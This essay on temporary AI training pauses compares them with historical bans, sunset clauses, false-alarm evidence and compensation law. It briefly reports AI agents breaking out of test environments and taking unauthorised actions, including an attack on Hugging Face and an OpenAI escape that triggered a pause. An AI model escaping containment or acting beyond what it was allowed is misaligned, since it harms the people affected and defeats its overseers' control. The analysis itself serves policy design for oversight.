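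The 60-day pause on H5N1 transmission research was meant to give people time to discuss the work, but that purpose did not define when research could restart. By the time the 60 days ended on 20 March, a meeting at WHO had recommended a longer pause, and the researchers set no new end date. *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (2012) describes how the pause, which began as time to explain the benefits of the work, continued so that authorities could review laboratory safety and security. It argued that autumn that these conditions had been met in some countries and were close to being met in others.

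The researchers ended the moratorium on 23 January 2013. In their letter, they gave almost the same reason as the article months earlier, that the aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", as CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports. By their own account, little had changed in the last few months of the pause.

Even then, only some laboratories could restart. Kawaoka had to keep waiting because the US government had not finished its rules on which H5N1 experiments it would fund, according to WGBH's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* (2013). Fouchier, who also received American money, told the story's reporter that the process might take up to three more years and asked, "how long do you want us to wait?" The rules came out about a month later.

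### Two American pauses on gain-of-function research

*Gain-of-function* research gives a virus or other organism new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) acknowledges that such studies help scientists judge which germs could cause a pandemic but also carry safety risks.

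The pause had no end date. It would last until the government adopted a new policy, according to Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. An advisory board on biosecurity would draft recommendations, participants at a conference would discuss them, the board would write a final version, and officials would turn it into policy. The aim was to finish in less than a year. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) also gave 2015 as the expected end.

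The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance based on them on 9 January 2017, but the pause continued until the health department adopted its own framework on 19 December, according to the *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Nearly a third of the pause came after the White House had settled the principles. The new framework allowed the work again, but the department had to review each project before it could be funded.

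The second pause began in May 2025. Institutions had prepared for a stricter policy due to take effect on 6 May, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH's *Implementation Update* told researchers to pause dangerous gain-of-function work until the new policy was in place.

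The White House had 120 days to issue a policy and missed that deadline on 2 September 2025. Reason (2025) quoted a critic who saw no practical obstacle to meeting it. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late, and did not end the pause.

Meanwhile, the condition for ending the pause had changed. In May 2025 it was a new policy, but in June NIH suspended funding "at least until implementation" of that policy. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension ends once agencies have published detailed guidance and set up an independent review body. The agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to publish the guidance, so the later deadline fell in November 2026. However, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 180 days for the guidance in its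 introduction and 120 days further on.

Projects may wait even longer. Universities have 180 days to set up their own committees, which they need before they can submit a proposal that might count as dangerous. The federal review body then has up to 90 days, "to the extent practicable", to make a recommendation. If everyone used the full time, a proposal would get its answer in April 2027, nearly two years after the pause began.

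In September 2026, 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd focus for a pause meant to prevent pandemics. Some of the other paused work was on antibodies and had no direct link to any germ. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of high-risk pathogen research, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict.

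The pause will become permanent for some projects because the new policy bans federal money for seven kinds of experiment. This confirms the halt through a general rule rather than a finding about each project. A review of individual AI training runs could not work that way, because it is meant to separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

### Swiss crops

In November 2005 Swiss voters banned the commercial growing of genetically modified crops for five years. About 56% voted for the ban, with majorities in every canton. Research trials remained legal.

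Parliament's first extension, to 2013, had a reasonable basis, because a national research programme on the benefits and risks of these crops had not finished. The programme reported in August 2012 and found no particular danger to health or the environment. A few months later parliament extended the ban again, to 2017. It has since extended the ban three more times, most recently until the end of 2030.

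The Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops should have ended in 2013 if it was a pause to gather evidence, but many supporters had reasons besides safety. Farmers' groups sell Swiss produce as free of genetic modification, consumers tend to prefer it that way, and the elected parliament voted for every extension. Opponents can say that the five-year limit misled people, although Swiss voters could have forced a referendum on an extension and never did.

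Pressure to change the Swiss ban now comes mostly from abroad. In *CRISPR*, Chandrasekhar and Hunt (2024) described a possible exception for gene editing, which alters a plant's own DNA, often without adding genes from another species. The European Union has since decided to treat some gene-edited plants like conventional ones. In *Gentech*, Schuller reports that both Swiss supporters and Swiss opponents of the technology responded by calling for action. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), Studer, a professor there, warns that separate Swiss rules would add bureaucracy and make it harder to exchange plant material.

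### Whaling and nuclear tests

The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. It also committed to a full assessment of whale stocks by 1990 at the latest, when it would consider new limits. The assessment started late and went on for years. By 1992 the Commission's scientists had a method for calculating safe catches. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but refused to use it until members also agreed on inspections. Talks on inspections collapsed in 2006.

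The whaling ban is hard to end because changing a catch limit takes a three-quarters majority, so just over a quarter of the members can keep it at zero. The ban also has majority support. In 2018 members rejected Japan's proposal to resume limited whaling by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the following year. Norway and Iceland had used formal objections to keep hunting.

The American nuclear test moratorium began with a law that President George H. W. Bush signed in October 1992. The law stopped tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more before a longer ban began in 1996. President Clinton extended the moratorium several times instead of using that allowance, and signed a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but the moratorium continued because the weapons laboratories learned to check old warheads with computer simulations and experiments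 that stop short of a nuclear explosion. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

This is probably the most successful overrun in the table, at least for people who wanted testing to stop. The nine-month pause gave the laboratories a reason to find a substitute for tests, and once they had one, every later president could keep the moratorium without giving up much.

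### Two bans that did not overrun

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared creating bacteria that could resist antibiotics or cause cancer. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with precautions that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. They also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments.

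*Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) dates the moratorium on recombinant DNA research from 1974 to 1976, presumably because NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976. The moratorium was short, but the guidelines that replaced it lasted for decades. NIH proposed new ones only in August 2026, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

The drilling ban had much stronger opponents. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. In late May the Interior Department stopped drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which halted work on 33 wells. Companies that supplied the rigs sued.

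On 22 June, federal judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban. He found that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig justified stopping all the others. The department's report had also wrongly implied that outside engineers endorsed the ban, when they had reviewed only the report's safety recommendations. An appeals court refused to reinstate the ban during the government's appeal. On 12 July the department issued a new order, which defined the ban by rig equipment instead of water depth and ran to 30 November. The department lifted that order on 12 October, seven weeks early, after writing new safety rules.

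The judge's order therefore did not end the ban, though it forced the department to give better reasons. Drilling also did not restart as soon as the ban was lifted. Companies needed permits under the new rules, and the department approved the first one for a well of the banned kind on 28 February 2011, nine months after the original order. Counted to that date, the drilling ban also lasted longer than planned. An AI authority could cause a similar delay if it lifted a pause on schedule and then took months to approve the conditions for a restart.

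### Why temporary bans overrun

People who start a ban often do not say what would end it. The flu researchers stopped to allow a discussion, and nobody could say when there had been enough. The American order of 2025 had an end condition, but the government wrote it and could change it. A condition that depends on someone else's test, such as whether a model can break into a hardened browser, would be harder to change.

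A temporary ban can last longer than planned when the body responsible for review is inactive or no longer exists. When the 2014 pause began, the biosecurity board was about to hold its first meeting in two years, according to Scientific American. In the case of in vitro fertilisation, US rules required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any research proposal before the government could fund it. The board's charter expired in 1980, and no administration appointed a new board. Federal money for the research remained unavailable until Congress removed the requirement in 1993, although nobody had announced a ban. A law that stops AI training until a panel has reviewed it could have the same effect if nobody appoints the panel.

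Bans also create groups that want to keep them. Swiss farmers gained a selling point, and governments that oppose whaling gained a policy that is popular at home. Meanwhile, opposition weakens, because whaling companies that have closed do not lobby and seed companies have little reason to fight over a small market they never entered. This cause probably matters less for a single training run, because the developer stays in business and wants to resume the run, although its rivals still gain from delay.

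Finally, officials risk more by lifting a ban than by keeping it. NIH lifted the first gain-of-function pause in 2017. After COVID-19 appeared, members of Congress spent years questioning the agency's leaders about the research it had funded, and showed much less interest in what flu scientists had failed to learn between 2014 and 2017. Officials deciding on the current pause will know this history. They rarely admit that fear of blame delayed a decision, so its effect on any particular one is hard to prove, but the incentive is obvious. It would be stronger for an AI model that might help with an attack a year after officials lifted its pause.

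These causes were weaker in the two bans that ended on schedule or early. Berg's group asked for a meeting at a set time, and many of the scientists who attended wanted to do the paused experiments. The drilling companies were losing large sums every day and could go to court. An AI developer would be in much the same position, which is the best reason to expect fewer overruns for AI. However, the FRONTIER Act would delay court review, so developers would mostly have to rely on its 45-day limit to end a pause on time, rather than on a lawsuit like the one in 2010.

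### How often legislatures renew temporary laws

Research on sunset clauses covers many more cases than the table, though most involve agencies, taxes and police powers rather than bans. The broadest evidence comes from American states, most of which adopted sunset laws for their agencies after Colorado did so in 1976. A 1982 survey of about 1,500 reviews by the campaign group Common Cause found that legislatures had abolished roughly one agency in five. Texas, which has kept its system longer than most, has also continued about four in five. Many of the abolished agencies were small boards that few people missed.

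Individual laws show the same pattern. Sixteen sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded police and intelligence powers after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. Congress also created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it 16 times before making it permanent in 2015. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act of 1974 was supposed to last six months, but successive versions stayed in force until the Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them.

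Other laws have expired on time. The US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended in March 2022, after two years. In both cases a strong group wanted the measure to end, and it could end without a vote.

Rules that make renewal easy lead to many renewals. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the President renews them, which takes little more than a published notice. Presidents have renewed the 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. The polio emergency, which a single official can renew, has also been renewed many times.

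Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–08 and found that those with a sunset clause were more likely to become law. Legislators seem to accept a measure more readily if they think it will end. A provisional pause on AI training is attractive for the same reason, so an authority that regularly kept pauses in place past their promised end would find the next one harder to impose.

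### How far to trust the comparison

The eight bans are a selected sample that favours overruns, because people still argue about bans that went on for decades but forget pauses that ended on time. Grady's 2012 article, for example, called the recombinant DNA moratorium the only earlier suspension of biomedical research in the United States. But Congress had also stopped federal funding for research on living fetuses in July 1974, until a commission could report. The commission reported the next spring, and the government lifted the ban that summer. People forget overruns too. In 1988 the health department stopped funding transplants of fetal tissue while advisers studied the ethics. The advisers found the research acceptable within the year, but the department kept the ban until 1993.

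Six of the eight bans overran, or 75%, but the true rate could be much lower if bans that ended on time were forgotten. If the list contains every overrun but only a quarter of the bans that ended on time, the true rate is six out of 14, or 43%. If it contains only a tenth of them, the rate is six out of 26, or 23%. Nobody knows which figure is closest. Even if the eight were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%.

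Planned length is also an unreliable measure. The 2014 funding pause had no end date, only an aim of finishing within a year, so officials broke no rule when they missed that target. A temporary measure can also end on time by becoming permanent, as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did for the reactors it had stopped in 2011.

Not every overrun is a failure, either. Swiss legislators, most members of the whaling commission and several American presidents reconsidered their bans and chose to keep them. If those extensions count as new decisions, three of the remaining five bans overran. All three were bans on research that ran long because reviews and rules were unfinished, and nobody seems to have chosen how long they lasted. They are the most similar to a provisional pause on AI training, which also waits for a review.

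A cautious estimate is that between a quarter and three-quarters of temporary bans on a line of research or a technology last well beyond their planned end. This range is a judgement from a handful of cases, and it is weak evidence about pauses of a few days, which leave less time for new interests to form. The size of the overruns is better established than their frequency. Of the six bans, the one that overran least lasted three times as long as planned. A 45-day AI pause extended in the same proportion would last four and a half months and, at the low estimate for a full stop, cost the developer about $2 billion.

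## False alarms and repeated pauses

Even a provisional pause that ends on time may have stopped a harmless training run. If dangerous runs are rare, most pauses triggered by a quick test will be false alarms, even when the test is fairly accurate.

### How many pauses would be justified

Suppose developers test 1,000 training runs, 20 of which are dangerous. A quick test catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

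- It flags 20 × 0.9 = 18 dangerous runs and misses two.
- It also flags 980 × 0.1 = 98 harmless runs.
- Of the 116 pauses that follow, 18 are justified, or about 15.5%.

The test raises between five and six false alarms for each true one. Harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. When dangerous runs are common, a much larger share of the test's flags are correct.

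| Share of runs that are dangerous | Justified pauses per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of pauses that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Nobody knows which row applies, and the answer probably depends on the danger. Breakouts from test environments were not rare in 2026. Kahn reports that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of unauthorised actions by its agents besides the attack on Hugging Face (*OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The bottom row may be closer to the truth for breakouts, but the ability to help someone build a biological weapon could be much rarer.

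A second quick test helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate, then of the 116 flagged runs it would on average flag 16.2 of the dangerous ones and 9.8 of the harmless ones, so about 62% of the remaining flags would be right, but the number of dangerous runs missed would rise from 2 to 3.8. If both tests contain questions the models saw in training, the second might wrongly flag half of the 98 harmless runs again, and then only 25% of the remaining flags would be right.

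Reviewers could also run the second test after the pause has started. If every false alarm lasted 30 days, the 98 harmless runs would lose a total of 2,940 days. If reviewers ran the second test in the first week and released every run that passed, the loss would fall to about 910 days, but they would also release nearly two of the 18 dangerous runs.

Developers would probably test each run many times during training. A harmless run tested at ten checkpoints, with a 10% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 65% chance of at least one pause if the errors are independent. Requiring two independent tests with that same false alarm rate to agree before each pause cuts the 65% to about 10%.

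### Whether people stop responding

The usual worry about false alarms is that people learn to ignore them, and the best-known evidence comes from hospitals. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. Specialists reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false.

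*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015) measured how staff responded to alarms, which the study above did not. The researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children over 210 hours. Nurses outside the room took longer to respond when they had received more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. This may partly reflect workload, since nurses with many alarms may be busier.

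Tornado warnings are closer in frequency to training pauses, because any one place gets only a few a year. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, after allowing for storm strength and other influences on casualties, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

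Later findings are less worrying. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's record of false alarms did not predict whether its residents would take shelter, and people who *believed* false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to do so. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms took less protective action but did not perceive more false alarms.

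LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of frost along with the advice improved both compliance and decisions.

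Simmons and Sutter studied deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but they could not observe why people died. The surveys measure what people say they do. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce compliance somewhat, and that the decline is gradual rather than sudden.

### The vaccine pauses of 2021

The pauses of two Covid-19 vaccines are the closest match to a provisional halt with a review. On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six women among nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. An advisory committee met the next day and postponed its decision to wait for more evidence. By its second meeting, on 23 April, investigators had found 15 cases among about eight million recipients. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume, and the agencies lifted the ten-day pause that day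 and added a warning.

Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March 2021 for 14 days, extended the suspension by three weeks, and on 14 April stopped using the vaccine permanently. Germany, France and Italy suspended it on 15 March and resumed four days later, after the European Medicines Agency found that its benefits outweighed its risks. Germany and France soon limited it to older people.

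Confidence in the paused vaccines fell. YouGov polls in March found that 61% of people in France thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was unsafe, up 18 points in a month, as did 55% in Germany, up 15 points. In the United States, the health research group KFF found in April that 46% of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the two main alternatives. About one in five unvaccinated adults said the pause had changed their mind about vaccination in some way.

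The pauses did less damage to vaccination in general. YouGov found that confidence in the other vaccines largely held up. *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine* (Sønderskov, Dinesen and Østergaard, 2021) reported much the same for Denmark, where the suspension was longest. American vaccinations peaked in the week the Johnson & Johnson pause began, but the most eager people had already been vaccinated by then, so the timing is weak evidence that the pause caused the decline.

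Regulators came to accept that the vaccines probably caused the clots, so these pauses were not false alarms. Some of the lost confidence was a reasonable response to a real, though very small, risk. The episode suggests that a public pause mainly damages the product concerned. A developer might therefore lose customers for a publicly paused model even if the review cleared it.

For AI, alarm fatigue would look different depending on who receives the alarm. Staff who watch automated monitors are in much the same position as nurses, and reviewers at Anthropic have already dismissed correct warnings as false. A developer can't ignore a binding order to stop a training run, but it can fight every order in court and lobby legislators to repeal the power to issue them. After five mistaken pauses, the official who issues the orders might also wait for stronger evidence before ordering a sixth,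 much as the H1N1 dispute may have made WHO slower to act on Ebola.

### Reactions to OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI has paused training twice within three months and expects to do so again, so its experience is early evidence of how people respond to repeated pauses. Neither pause was a false alarm, and the main complaint was that the first had not worked. Kahn writes that the September escape was the first OpenAI had reported since announcing security improvements in August, and that it suggested those improvements were insufficient. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who criticised "ad hoc" slowdowns, told Nolan that companies also needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing".

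Others doubted the motive for pausing. After the August pause, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reported comments from internet users who called it fashionable marketing. One asked whether "paused for safety reasons" would become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. In September, *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) reported that experts who spoke to the Russian radio station Business FM doubted that OpenAI would really give its rivals time and suspected an element of publicity. In Washington, the distrust extended beyond pauses. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks, a White House AI adviser, suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated".

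The charge that the pauses were for publicity is weak for the September pause, because OpenAI had to admit in the same announcement that its new safeguards had failed. It fits Anthropic even less well. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company was probably already holding back some of its riskier training environments, and if it had wanted publicity, it would have said so then instead of waiting until the end of the month.

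The suspicion that a pause hides a disappointing run is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't see how the run was going. An auditor with access to the training records could check.

The evidence is a somewhat better fit for the opposite complaint, that companies pause too rarely. If companies had paused on evidence as weak as the quick test in the 2% example, about five in six pauses would have been mistakes, and the chance that all four company pauses of 2026 were justified would have been about one in 1,700. Either the danger was much more common than 2%, the companies waited for stronger evidence, or they did not disclose their false alarms.

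In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause by a single company that ends if its rivals do not follow. He also warns that promises conditional on what rivals do would require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do. This suggests that companies will wait for clearer evidence before pausing, so excessive false alarms are more likely under a regulator than under voluntary pausing.

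### Using pauses to delay a rival

Other people could exploit a regulator's power to pause training. A full stop costs a developer at least $15 million a day, while a complaint to the regulator might cost a rival a few thousand dollars to write. If a new pause could start as soon as the last one ended, four 45-day pauses would last six months. If they applied to every leading American developer, they would use up most of the estimated four-to-eight-month lead over China.

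American drug law shows what happens when a competitor can start a delay automatically. Under a 1984 law, the FDA generally can't approve a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug for up to 30 months if the brand-name maker sues the applicant for patent infringement within 45 days of receiving notice, even if the lawsuit is weak. The Federal Trade Commission's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) found that the makers of eight drugs had registered further patents and sued again, adding between four and 40 months to the first delay. Courts had ruled on the later patents for four of these drugs, and each time found them invalid or not infringed. In 2003 Congress limited brand-name companies to one 30-month delay per application in most cases.

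An AI authority should avoid giving rivals an automatic trigger of that kind. Under the FRONTIER Act only the Commerce Secretary could order a pause, so a competitor would have to persuade an official or an auditor first. That would make abuse harder, but a false, plausible report could still be enough for a decision that needs no technical assessment. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped after four leading companies endorsed a possible pause. Once AI developers are publicly traded, someone who could trigger a pause could also profit by betting against their shares.

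Governments already suspect each other of this. China called the American companies' push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In the United States, Olson reports, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. A company that is ahead and has a finished model to sell might welcome a pause that stops everybody.

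### Limits on repeated pauses

The simplest limit is to extend the new-evidence rule for renewals to any second pause of the same run. The September escape at OpenAI would easily have qualified as new evidence. An old test repeated on a later checkpoint must also count as new, since a model that has trained for another month is in effect a different model. One drawback is that an authority might withhold some evidence at the first pause to save it for a second. Requiring the authority to give the review panel everything it has on the first day would reduce that temptation.

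Each further pause could require stronger proof. English police can hold a suspect for 24 hours before charging them, a senior officer can extend this to 36 hours, and only a court can extend it further, up to 96 hours for most serious offences. Similarly, a first pause in AI training could require one failed test, and a renewal could require two. In the example where 2% of runs are dangerous, a run that fails one quick test has a 16% chance of being dangerous. After it fails a second independent test the chance is 62%, and after a third it is 94%. But some dangers, above all in biology, have no quick second test. In those cases the pause would end because nobody could produce the proof in time, even though the run was no less likely to be dangerous.

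An authority could publish how every past pause turned out, including those it lifted as mistaken. The US National Weather Service keeps such a record, which has let researchers study false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment suggests also publishing an estimated chance of danger with each pause. People would then expect most pauses announced with a 16% chance of danger to be mistakes, and would have less reason to treat each mistake as a scandal.

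A record of how often pauses proved justified would take years to become useful. If three of the first 20 were justified, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Confirmed halts would also be hard to score, because nobody would see the harm they prevented. Some results would have to stay secret.

**Penalties for bad faith.** If a state abuses its right to demand a surprise inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's council can consider making that state pay part of the cost. No state is publicly known to have used the right since the treaty took effect in 1997, so the penalty is untested. Penalties also discourage honest warnings, because when five out of six alarms are wrong, a penalty for being wrong would fall mostly on people who reported in good faith. A penalty should apply only to those who knew their report was false, which is hard to prove, particularly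 against a foreign government.

### Why a cap on paused days can fail

A cap on total paused days in a year protects a developer most directly, and trade law has a version of it. World Trade Organization members can temporarily restrict imports that are seriously harming a domestic industry. They can impose a restriction of 180 days or less on the same product no more than twice in five years, and must wait a year after one begins before imposing another.

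The length of a pause depends on when the count starts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts the September pause as 11 days, starting from the escape, while counting from the announcement gives about six. Under a 30-day cap, OpenAI would have had five days left for the rest of the year by the first count and ten by the second. A cap also needs a rule for partial restrictions, or a developer that lost internet access for a month would use up as many days as one that had to shut down.

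The more serious problem is that as models become more dangerous, they trigger more pauses, which use up the cap. Suppose a developer tests 20 runs a year with the quick test, each pause lasts 30 days, and the cap is 90 days. If 2% of runs are dangerous, the test flags about 2.3 runs a year. Pausing them takes about 70 days, so the cap rarely matters. If 20% are dangerous, the test flags about 5.2 runs, and pausing them all would take 156 days. The cap allows only three pauses, so the other flagged runs keep training, although each has a 69% chance of being dangerous.

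A developer could also deliberately use up the allowance by reporting minor findings early in the year and accepting short pauses on unimportant runs before starting the run it cared about.

Counting only false alarms towards the cap would fix most of this. In the more dangerous year, about 1.6 of the 5.2 pauses would be false alarms, using about 48 days, so the authority could still act on every flag. In the safer year, nearly all the pauses would count, as they should. An authority close to its limit would then have a reason to avoid admitting false alarms, so the independent panel, not the authority, should classify each pause. Unresolved pauses would need a rule too. Counting each as half a false alarm is crude, but it would give the authority a reason to finish its tests.

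## Compensating developers for unfounded pauses

A cap on paused days limits how much a developer can lose to false alarms, but it doesn't compensate the developer for those losses. A full 30-day stop costs roughly $450 million to $3.3 billion. If the review then finds no danger, most existing law leaves the bulk of that loss with the developer.

### Refunds and bonds

Dumping usually means exporting goods for less than they sell for at home. A country whose producers suffer from it can add a duty to the imports, and the WTO's *Anti-Dumping Agreement* (1994) lets it start before its investigation is over. Article 7 sets three conditions:

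1. The country has formally opened an investigation, announced it and given the companies concerned a proper chance to comment.
2. It has made a preliminary finding of both dumping and injury.
3. It judges that the measure is necessary to prevent injury while the investigation continues.

The measure can't begin until 60 days after the investigation opens. It can last up to four months, or six if exporters with a significant share of the trade ask for longer. The limits rise to six and nine months if the authority is also considering whether a smaller duty would be enough. Under the agreement, a deposit or bond is preferable to an outright duty.

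Under Article 10 of the WTO Anti-Dumping Agreement, a country must promptly refund the deposits and release the bonds if its final finding is negative. If the final duty is lower than the provisional one, the importer gets the difference back, but if it is higher, the country can't collect the difference for the provisional period.

The refund does not cover sales that the importer lost while its goods cost more. A government can easily pay the refund because it already holds the money, but it would need new funds to repay what a developer loses in a training pause.

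Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that wants a restraining order or preliminary injunction from an American federal court must first post security, usually a bond, in an amount the judge considers proper. The bond covers the other side's costs and damages if it turns out that the court should not have issued the order. The restrained party doesn't have to show that the judge acted unreasonably at the time. Similarly, an AI training pause that proves unfounded would often have been a sensible decision on the evidence then available.

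The bond covers the loss only if the judge set it high enough. In 1983 the Supreme Court confirmed that a party harmed by a mistaken injunction cannot claim damages without a bond, and courts generally treat the bond as the most that party can recover. Bonds in commercial disputes can be large. In 1990 Nintendo obtained an injunction that kept the toy company Galoob from selling the Game Genie, a device that altered Nintendo's games. Nintendo lost the case, and Galoob collected the whole $15 million bond. In suits brought in the public interest, judges often set a token amount or waive the bond.

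The rule also exempts the federal government, so an agency that persuaded a court to stop a training run would post nothing.

### Temporary bans and property rights

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts sometimes treat a regulation as a taking if it destroys most of the property's value.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court considered two moratoria that stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while an agency wrote a plan to protect the lake. The owners argued that temporarily losing all use of their land was automatically a taking, which would entitle them to compensation. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. It held that a temporary ban does not make land worthless,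 because the owner can build once the ban ends, and that paying for every delay would make ordinary government too expensive or push officials into hasty decisions.

Owners can still win compensation under a case-by-case test, which weighs the economic loss, the investor's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. The Court suggested that a moratorium of more than a year deserves special scepticism. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought a ban of this length was no different from the government renting the land, which it would have to pay for.

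A developer would probably lose under this test, because a 45-day pause on one run leaves it with its chips, saved checkpoint and other models. Its own warnings to investors could also weaken its case. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus notes that actions like the June 2026 order could happen again, so the company could hardly claim that a later order was unexpected. Developers do still make takings arguments. Lawfare reports that xAI used one against a California law requiring it to publish information about its training data, which xAI regards as a trade secret.

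### Germany's nuclear moratorium

In 2010 the German parliament extended the lives of nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, federal and state governments had the seven oldest reactors shut down for three months of safety checks. An eighth was already out of service. None of the eight ran again, because a law passed that summer ended their right to operate. The law also set closing dates for the other nine.

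The energy companies brought separate claims over the three-month moratorium and over the exit law, and the results were very different.

RWE challenged the moratorium order against its two Biblis reactors. In 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled the order illegal because officials had not given RWE a proper hearing beforehand and had not adequately justified the shutdown. RWE then claimed €235 million. E.ON and EnBW obeyed their orders without going to court, then later claimed about €380 million and €260 million. Regional courts dismissed both claims in 2016, mainly because the companies could have tried to prevent the loss by challenging the orders at the time. No court awarded damages for the moratorium, and the companies eventually dropped these claims as part of wider agreements with the government.

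In December 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the nuclear exit law. It found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the companies' property. However, it required compensation for electricity allowances from 2002 that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use, and for investments that companies had made in reliance on the 2010 extension before the moratorium began. In 2020 the court ruled that Parliament's first attempt at a compensation law was inadequate. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall and €880 million to RWE.

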